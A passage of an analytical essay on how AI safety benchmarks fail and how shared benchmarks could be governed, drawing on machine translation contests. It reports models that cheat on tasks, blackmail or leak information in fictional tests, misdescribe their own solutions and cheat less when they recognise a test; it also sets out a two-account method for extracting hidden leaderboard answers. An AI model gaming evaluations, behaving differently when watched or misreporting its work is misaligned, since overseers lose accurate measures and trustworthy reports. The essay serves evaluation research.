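| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Lack of social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
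| WMDP, biology | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked capability as closely as one capability test usually tracks another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The negative correlations mean that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

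An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users get more accurate answers. But the company can't credit its safety team for that, and safety researchers would probably do more good by working on problems that persist as models grow. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a benchmark that returned random numbers would have one.

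The choice of metric can decide the matter even when the questions stay the same. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 99 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy:

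$$0^2+0.6\times0.4=0.24\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.09^2+0.9\times0.1\approx0.10$$

An overconfident model can easily beat a better-calibrated one on the Brier score if it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric based on calibration error alone.

Warnings about proper use may not prevent benchmarks from being misused. BBQ's developers included questions with clear answers only as a check on the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind still reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric, although those scores had a 0.77 correlation with capability. Unlearning researchers had ignored similar warnings from the developers of the benchmarks they used.

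Later studies mostly support Ren and colleagues, with some complications. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong, or answer correctly that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reads carelessly. A company that publishes only BBQ accuracy may therefore be publishing a second reasoning score.

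Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that even within one benchmark, the correlation between safety scores and capability could depend on the metric. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. Scores that weighted safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information.

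A model can also score as safe because it is weak. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks. The safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that correctly identified only 4 per cent of the safe records in R-Judge. But Mistral-Nemo, which did slightly worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge, was among the least safe on AgentHarm, so weakness can't fully explain Llama's score.

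### Checking the scores against people

Critics of BLEU could make their case because bilingual readers could say which of two translations was better. Some safety failures allow a similar check. For example, an expert can read an agent's code and see whether it cheated. For many other risks, researchers care about real-world harm, which they can't cause on purpose to validate a test. Instead, they measure refusals or score the text's toxicity, as they did for years with Perspective API. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

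Human raters also disagree about safety in ways that adding more raters won't fix. Translation raters disagree a great deal too, but much of that is carelessness or noise, which averaging reduces. A developer of a mental health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. The project needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Another developer thought benchmarks should record the disagreement, because what people consider a harmful stereotype differs between countries. If that is right, a metric that matches the average rater perfectly may still be wrong for many of the model's users.

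### Rare and costly failures

BLEU's inventors relied on errors cancelling out over hundreds of sentences. That works for average quality, but a single serious safety failure may matter more than thousands of good answers. If a model passes all $n$ independent test items, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

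A model can score perfectly on 1,000 items and still fail on 0.3 per cent of similar requests, or 3,000 in a million.

Test items also rarely occur in the proportions that users produce. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column here follows their formula. (Their own figures for violence and sexual content don't.)

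| Kind of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Unrefused, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the model would let through about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. Frequency alone doesn't measure risk, though. Requests for help with a biological weapon are very rare, so this calculation would make them look unimportant. A useful measure would also need to include severity, which most of the reviewed benchmarks don't grade.

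Low failure rates are less reassuring when determined attackers can keep trying. On Gray Swan's test of chemical weapons safeguards, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeed 1.4 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't fully independent, and success also depends on skill. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8 per cent of the attempts worked, but only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once.

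Other failures are common enough for an ordinary benchmark to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated. The lessons from translation should apply best to tests like this, where failures are frequent and someone can verify them.

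### The value of a good score

A high BLEU score helped researchers publish and laboratories keep their DARPA funding. A good safety score can do the same and also reassure customers, journalists and governments. Ren and colleagues name public relations and grant applications as two sources of safetywashing. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, so that they could say their product was fine.

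The law puts some pressure on companies to evaluate their models, but not yet with a particular test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies with the most powerful models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. It lists benchmarks alongside methods such as red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, but doesn't prescribe a specific benchmark. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks doesn't endorse one either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) says that the EU's AI Act, NIST's broader risk management framework and China's rules for generative AI also don't specify one.

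Companies therefore have a reason to report good safety results and are largely free to choose which ones. In this respect, safety evaluation is more like the computer hardware market before manufacturers agreed on shared tests than like translation under DARPA.

### Models that recognise a test

A statistical translation system processed test sentences the same way it processed customers' sentences, but some language models can apparently distinguish tests from ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

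Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests. If it misbehaves at a rate $a$ in those tests and $b$ in the rest, then

$$\text{measured rate}=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

A model might cheat on 30 per cent of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognised half the tests, its measured cheating rate would be 15 per cent. If the next version recognised nine out of ten, the measured rate would fall to 3 per cent, but users would see no improvement. Writing new test items would expose a contaminated benchmark, but it wouldn't reveal this cheating if the model recognised the new items too.

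Some early evidence of this comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The pseudonymous writer peralice describes giving two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

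This experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from the model noticing one on its own, and the sentence may just have reminded it to behave. But a second observation supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than earlier models on a set of such traps, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program. peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating, because the automatic grader's flags looked like false alarms until a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

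Developers have responded by no longer relying on fixed tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. But outsiders can't easily repeat this monitoring, so it can't serve as a public standard as BLEU did.

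### Is fragmentation the bigger problem?

Solanke argues that safety evaluation's main problem is fragmentation, because researchers have many benchmarks but no shared way to choose among them or interpret their scores. On this view, warnings about a single standard are premature. The inflated results in search and metric learning give this view some support.

The safety benchmarks disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues ranked the same 18 models on three tests of agent safety and got three quite different rankings. Desai and colleagues found that tests of refusal often agreed only weakly with each other, as did tests of bias. Using the same scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as being meant to measure the same thing.

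Even on a common suite, models' rankings can depend on how unclear answers are scored. Shaik and colleagues ran five popular suites on 26 small models. In several of the suites, an answer gets 1 if it is safe, 0 if it is harmful and 0.5 if the judge can't tell. A model that refuses half of all harmful requests and obeys the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that produces only gibberish. The judge couldn't classify many of the small models' answers, and the rankings changed substantially when the researchers scored those answers differently.

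But some of the disagreement is legitimate. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise danger, while AgentHarm tests what an agent does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the scores would hide these differences, and a developer could raise the average by improving whichever score was easiest to improve.

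Comparing only a few models can also make benchmarks appear to conflict when they don't. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

For someone choosing between two models today, fragmentation is probably the more serious problem, because which one looks safer depends so much on the test. But fragmentation doesn't protect the field from the failures of a single standard. Hundreds of safety benchmarks exist, yet companies often report only BBQ for bias. Customers then get a narrow measure and can't easily tell that other tests would have given a different result.

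### Four predictions

The safest prediction is that BBQ will stay in wide use despite the evidence against it, as BLEU did for well over a decade. BBQ also has no obvious successor. Of the flagship models released in the second half of 2027 with results on any public bias benchmark in their documentation, most should still have results on BBQ alone. If most have results on a second benchmark or on a replacement for BBQ, the prediction is wrong, and safety evaluation corrects itself faster than machine translation did.

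Test recognition will probably spread beyond Fable 5.2. If someone repeats peralice's experiment on new flagship models from at least three developers by the end of 2027, the added sentence should cut cheating by half or more in most of them. Changes of less than a quarter in most models would suggest that Fable 5.2 was an exception or that the original result was a fluke. This prediction is much less certain, because developers are working on the problem and there is little evidence for the prediction so far.

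When models face new attacks, their ranking on private misuse tests should change less than their scores. The same happened when researchers tested ImageNet classifiers on new photographs, and jailbreak defences have usually looked much weaker against new attacks. If, by the end of 2027, an outside group uses newly developed methods to attack at least ten of the models in Gray Swan's chemical or biological tests, its ranking should have a correlation of at least 0.7 with Gray Swan's, and the attacks' typical success rate should be higher. A correlation below 0.4, or no rise in the success rate, would count against this prediction. The most likely exception is a model whose developer trained it specifically on attacks like Gray Swan's, as developers did with metrics at WMT25.

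By the end of 2028, neither the EU nor NIST is likely to have named a public safety benchmark that all general-purpose models must run. Their documents so far describe methods but leave the choice of test open, and any official choice would be easy to criticize because raters disagree about what is harmful. This prediction would be wrong if a binding rule or final guidance required a benchmark by name. Such a requirement would also give every developer the same target at once, so scores on that benchmark would probably diverge from results on other tests of the same risk within a few model releases.

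## Which rules for running a shared benchmark have worked

The third position in the dispute is that a field should keep a common standard, but also test it, renew it and put someone in charge of it. This view is compatible with most of the evidence on both sides. Search and metric learning suffered from a lack of common rules. Translation and toxicity research had standards, but nobody had both the job of checking them and the power to replace them. If neglect caused most of the damage, abandoning standards would recreate the problems seen in search.

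The practical weakness of this position is that maintaining a benchmark costs money every year and gives whoever does it power over the field. It therefore matters which rules have worked and what drawbacks they had.

### New texts every year

WMT has the longest record of renewing a test. It began as a workshop in 2006, became a conference in 2016, and held its twentieth meeting in 2025. For the 2025 test, the organisers used news articles from February, posts on the social network Mastodon from March and April, and a story that an amateur writer posted online in April. Kocmi and colleagues explain that they looked for the most recent material available so that few systems would have been trained on it. Professional translators produced the reference translations.

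WMT (2026) scheduled only two weeks for teams to translate the texts, from their release on 18 June to the deadline on 2 July. In 2025, a team could upload several versions to an anonymous leaderboard but had to name one as its official entry within a week of the deadline.

This rule works well against test-set overfitting, because the texts are only four months old and researchers have not had years to choose methods by their results on them. It also limits contamination, but less completely, because the articles and posts were already online before the contest and only the translations were new.

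Because WMT uses new texts each year, scores from different years aren't comparable. If the best system scores 80 one year and 85 the next, the systems may have improved or the texts may have been easier. WMT's "constrained" category partly solves this by accepting only published models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Anyone can run last year's best small system on this year's texts to see how much of the change comes from the test. This isn't possible with a closed commercial system once its provider has replaced it.

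### Letting people decide the ranking

WMT bases its official ranking on human ratings. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues published an early, provisional ranking based on automatic scores, and the system ranked first did less well with human raters. WMT decided not to publish early automatic results for 2026.

Human evaluation is expensive, but less so than one might expect. In 2025, annotators scored passages from 0 to 100 in 14 of the language pairs. They gave about 106,000 ratings and spent an average of 72 seconds on each, according to figures from Kocmi and colleagues. That comes to about 2,100 hours, or eight hours per system in each language pair. At a hypothetical 30 dollars an hour, the ratings would cost about 63,000 dollars, not counting the reference translations or the organisers' time. A conference with sponsors can afford that once a year, but a doctoral student who wants to compare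 20 variants of a system every week can't, so automatic metrics will stay in use between contests.

The ratings also vary in quality. The correlation between annotators who rated the same material ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Two of the 14 language pairs had only one annotator, so agreement could not be measured for them. The organisers had dropped their usual quality checks, which they considered costly and unreliable. Instead, they gave every annotator for a language the same extra task, which let them estimate who was unusually strict or careless.

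A more serious weakness is that the ratings depend on sponsors. In 2026 WMT removed English–Korean from its metrics contest because it couldn't get human ratings for that pair, and English–Japanese because it might not get them either.

The sponsors also include Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Tencent, which all build translation systems. In 2025 Cohere's employees rated the English–Italian translations, although Cohere had an entry in the contest and one of its models helped to produce the automatic ranking. There's no sign that the raters favoured their employer. Cohere's entry came second in the automatic ranking for Italian, but their ratings put it between fifth and seventh. A field should still avoid this arrangement if it can find other raters.

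### A contest for the metrics themselves

WMT also runs a competition for metrics. Teams use their metrics to score the translations from the main contest without seeing the human ratings, and the organisers rank the metrics by how well they agree with those ratings. This costs little extra because the ratings are already paid for as part of the main contest. In 2025, WMT merged the metrics competition with a separate one for metrics that work without a reference translation (WMT, 2025).

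Agreement on ordinary translations can hide a blind spot that matters only occasionally, such as a missing "not". WMT therefore also invites people to attack the metrics, in three rounds:

1. *Breaking.* A group of "breakers" writes examples that it expects metrics to get wrong. One example might pair a correct translation with a copy that reverses the meaning.
2. *Scoring.* The organisers mix these examples with the ordinary test data, and the teams that built the metrics score everything.
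3. *Analysis.* The breakers get the scores back and report which metrics failed.

Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists conference papers on whether metrics treat omitted and added words alike, and on gender bias in how metrics score sentences about occupations. A metric's developers would have little reason to look for such faults themselves.

Holding a contest between metrics is probably the WMT rule most worth copying in other fields. It helped translation researchers move on from BLEU, and it keeps the choice of metric open. Lavie and colleagues found in 2025 that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation were better at scoring single passages. Researchers might therefore need two metrics, which they wouldn't have learned with one official metric and no contest.

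WMT can't make anyone use the winner, however, and a winning metric may do badly once developers have tuned their systems to it.

### Hidden test items

Organisers who can't afford new items every year can hide the old ones. The industry consortium MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language. The consortium publishes some prompts for practice and keeps the rest for the official test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related benchmark whose organisers withhold all the attacks they use, partly to prevent overfitting and partly because the attacks could be misused.

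Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could correct the faulty answers in WorkBench, the benchmark of office tasks, because the answers were public. As a compromise, MLCommons shows the full evidence only to approved auditors and trusted researchers. That should catch some errors if the auditors have time and the organisers don't approve only friendly ones.

Organisers also can't easily keep items secret from a company whose model runs on its own servers, because they have to send it the questions. WMT collects translations from commercial models this way too, but the risk is small because it uses each text in only one official contest. A private test that stays the same for five years has probably been sent to every major developer's servers many times, and its organisers depend on the developers' promises not to keep or use the questions.

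Scores also leak information about the hidden answers. The competition site Kaggle slows this by limiting how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores. Blum and Hardt describe such measures as poorly understood rules of thumb and propose a rule whose effect they can prove.

### The Ladder

Their rule, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best. The host first chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and then does the following for each entry:

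1. Score the entry privately.
2. Compare the result with the score now on display for that team.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, display it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise leave the old score on display.

Suppose a team enters the Letterbox task of spotting urgent letters, and the margin is one point.

| Entry | Score on the test letters | Score the team sees |
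|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 70 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 71 |

The team can't tell that its second entry was slightly better than its first or that its third was much worse. This defeats the attack in which someone submits lists of random answers and keeps those that score above 50 per cent. After the first list, almost every list leaves the displayed score unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which ones to keep.

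Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed score stays close to the true performance of the team's best entry so far. With $k$ entries and $n$ test items, the error is very likely to be at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

On an ordinary leaderboard the worst error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is far worse when $k$ is large. In their proof, Blum and Hardt count the histories of displayed scores that a team could have seen. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, however many entries the team sends, and this limits the number of possible histories. A team's next entry can depend on the hidden answers only through its history, so Blum and Hardt could list every entry that might follow from any history and treat the whole list as if it had been fixed in advance.

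The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers, though. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) derived a similar limit that also covers people with $M$ accounts, of the order of $(M\log k/n)^{1/3}$. With 10,000 test items ($n$) and 1,000 entries ($k$) from one account, Zheng's formula allows an error of about 14 percentage points at the 95 per cent level. A million entries would raise that only to 17 points, but ten accounts would raise it to 28. These are worst cases, and ordinary errors would be much smaller. Still, by Zheng's estimate, guaranteeing precision to within one point would take about a million test items, and leading systems often differ by less than a point.

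Zheng also showed how easily small changes to the rule can go wrong. Hiding all scores and displaying only the exact ranks seems safer, but someone with two accounts can beat it:

1. Submit a list of yes-or-no answers from one account, and the same list with one answer changed from the other. Whichever account ranks higher has that answer right.
2. Take the better list, change another answer, and submit it from the account that is behind. If that account moves ahead, keep the change.
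3. Repeat until every answer is right.

With 200 letters, this takes about 200 entries. A leaderboard can prevent it by showing teams with similar scores as tied, as the Ladder does when it rounds.

Zheng also broke a version of the Ladder that Blum and Hardt had offered for hosts who don't want to choose a margin. That version uses a significance test instead, and a tiny difference between two nearly identical entries is enough to pass it. An attacker can therefore climb the leaderboard steadily by swapping one yes and one no at a time.

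There is little evidence from real use of the Ladder. Blum and Hardt used it to rescore the entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the resulting leaderboard didn't differ significantly from the original. But that contest had little overfitting, so the experiment shows mainly that the rule does little harm. Most Kaggle contests also had little overfitting, so the Ladder probably matters most where people have a strong reason to cheat. It protects a suite much less well if the suite shows several scores per entry. The rule is easy for a host to run. The main drawback is for researchers, who no longer learn about small improvements, including real ones.

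### Versions, revisions and retirement

Software libraries have version numbers, and their maintainers usually warn users before dropping support for an old version. Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no equivalent system and that researchers have no settled rule for when to revise or retire one. People keep citing a benchmark long after the conditions under which its makers checked it have changed.

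Versioning is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose the Letterbox group corrects the clerk's word lists for 10 of the 200 test letters, and the same program's score rises from 62 to 64. Unless papers name the version, a reader will think the 64 came from a better program. The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source toolkit for testing language models, give every task a version number. Hartmann and colleagues report that contributors must raise the number whenever a change would affect results, and record the date and the reason.

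Larger revisions can get a new name. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many disciplines, and later issued a refined 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. A separate name makes readers less likely to confuse the two sets of scores. But a developer can still report whichever score looks better, unless the benchmark's maintainers say clearly that the new version replaces the old one.

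Retiring a benchmark is harder, because nobody wants to lose a long series of results. Jigsaw's closure of Perspective API is mostly an example of how not to do it. Hartmann and colleagues think releasing the models and the raters' instructions at closure would cost very little. They contrast the closure with Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta and was handed to MLCommons in 2022 instead of being shut down.

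WMT, the annual machine translation competition, uses each set of test texts once and then recommends it to later teams as practice material. This fixed schedule avoids most of the argument over when to replace a test, because nobody has to prove that the old texts are no longer useful. Benchmarks with expensive items can't be replaced every year, but their owners could announce in advance what would trigger a replacement, such as saturation.

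### Who should own a benchmark

OpenAI quietly paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and promised verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise. A benchmark with such a sponsor needs at least public disclosure of the funding from the start and a written ban on training, both of which cost little or nothing, as well as some problems that the sponsor never sees.

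Companies pay for WMT as well, but several rivals share the cost, WMT names them publicly, and no sponsor supplies the whole test. A consortium such as MLCommons can offer similar protection, because no single member can close a benchmark by losing interest. MLCommons is a non-profit business association under American law, and its working group on AI risk includes people from industry, universities and civil society.

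However, a consortium isn't fully independent of the companies it tests. Staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm helped write MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark, and MLCommons consults industry partners and others before it decides what to publish. Maple and colleagues say this consultation is meant to keep working attacks from spreading, which is a good reason for it. But it could also let a company soften or delay an embarrassing result, so publishing what the partners asked for and what changed would help.

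Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective API.

| Requirement | What the owners should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, with a version that papers can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before |
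| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open, free of any one company and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders audit the model, its training data and the labelling rules |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities, and record their disagreements |
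| Accountability | Audit the tool continuously, and publish the findings and the repairs |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

Hartmann and colleagues think seven of these apply to any measuring tool. Contextuality is specific to abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter only when people dispute the concept being measured, as they often do with safety. Nobody has yet built a tool to this list, though Hartmann and colleagues name projects that already meet parts of it, including MLCommons for independence, accountability and sustainability.

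The transparency requirement in the list applies to the tool that scores text, so organisers can publish that tool and still keep the test items private. Teams can then tune their systems to the published scorer, as translation teams did with COMET, so a final check by people or by a different metric is still needed.

Funding is the least developed part of the proposal. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what a successor would cost, and they acknowledge that maintenance is needed long after research grants end. They want three professional associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. They also argue that the main obstacle is how little credit researchers get for such work. That is plausible, since many people proposed new translation metrics but few checked how papers used the old one.

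### Matching rules to failures

Each rule helps with some failures and does nothing about others.

| Rule | Test-set overfitting | Metric overfitting | Poor construct validity | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test items each year | Yes | No | Only if the new items come from more realistic sources | Sponsors, for collecting and labelling |
| Hidden items, few submissions | Yes, until the items leak | No | No | The host |
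| The Ladder | Yes, for a single score | No | No | The host, for a larger test set |
| Human ratings decide the ranking | Only with new items | Yes | Partly | Sponsors, for about eight hours per system and language pair at WMT |
| A contest for metrics | No | Finds metrics that teams have learned to exploit | Partly, through the breakers' examples | Mostly volunteers, using ratings already paid for |
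| Versions and planned retirement | Yes, if retirement comes early enough | Lets owners replace the metric | Lets owners correct or replace the test | The maintainers, or whoever employs them |
| Independent owner | No | No | No | Members' fees, grants or a professional association |

The remedies for poor construct validity are the weakest. Most of these rules keep testing honest but don't ensure that the test measures the right thing, so the best protection is still to compare scores with results in real use. An independent owner doesn't directly fix any of the three failures, but makes it more likely that someone will apply the other rules when a powerful company opposes them.

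No rule in the table prevents a field from narrowing. WMT renews its texts every year and its metrics fairly often, yet nearly all the teams in 2025 built their entries on large language models, perhaps because those models translate best. Critics like Koch or Peterson would reply that a well-run contest can still reward only one kind of merit. WMT's constrained category partly addresses this by ranking small, open models separately.

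### The rules applied to unlearning

The OpenUnlearning toolkit would be a good candidate for these rules. TOFU, its benchmark about invented authors, is the easiest part to renew.

Each year, organisers could ask teams to submit code instead of scores, then invent 200 new authors and run the code on them. With 40 teams, three sizes of forget set, five repetitions of each and 15 minutes per run on the smallest model, the contest would take about 150 hours on one graphics card, which most universities could provide.

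New authors alone wouldn't stop a filter that looks for full names. A breaking round like WMT's would help more, because other researchers could write questions that give only a surname, or that ask about a forgotten author and a retained one together, and the organisers would add them to the test.

Human ratings matter less in machine unlearning than in translation, because organisers can compare each model with a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They would train the reference themselves and keep it private so that teams couldn't tune their models to match it. The comparison would catch methods such as GradDiff, which forget well but fail on privacy.

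A contest for unlearning metrics would be harder to run. The organisers can't be sure whether a submitted method has removed the knowledge, so they have no equivalent of WMT's human ratings. They could include some models whose state they know, such as one that has only learned to refuse, and check which metrics wrongly report that it has forgotten. The toolkit's creators could maintain the code and its version numbers, but if they want to enter their own methods, someone else should run the contest.

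Even then, the contest would leave out real people's data and large commercial models. Companies legally required to delete such data are the obvious ones to pay for a harder test, and several should share the cost so that none can control it.
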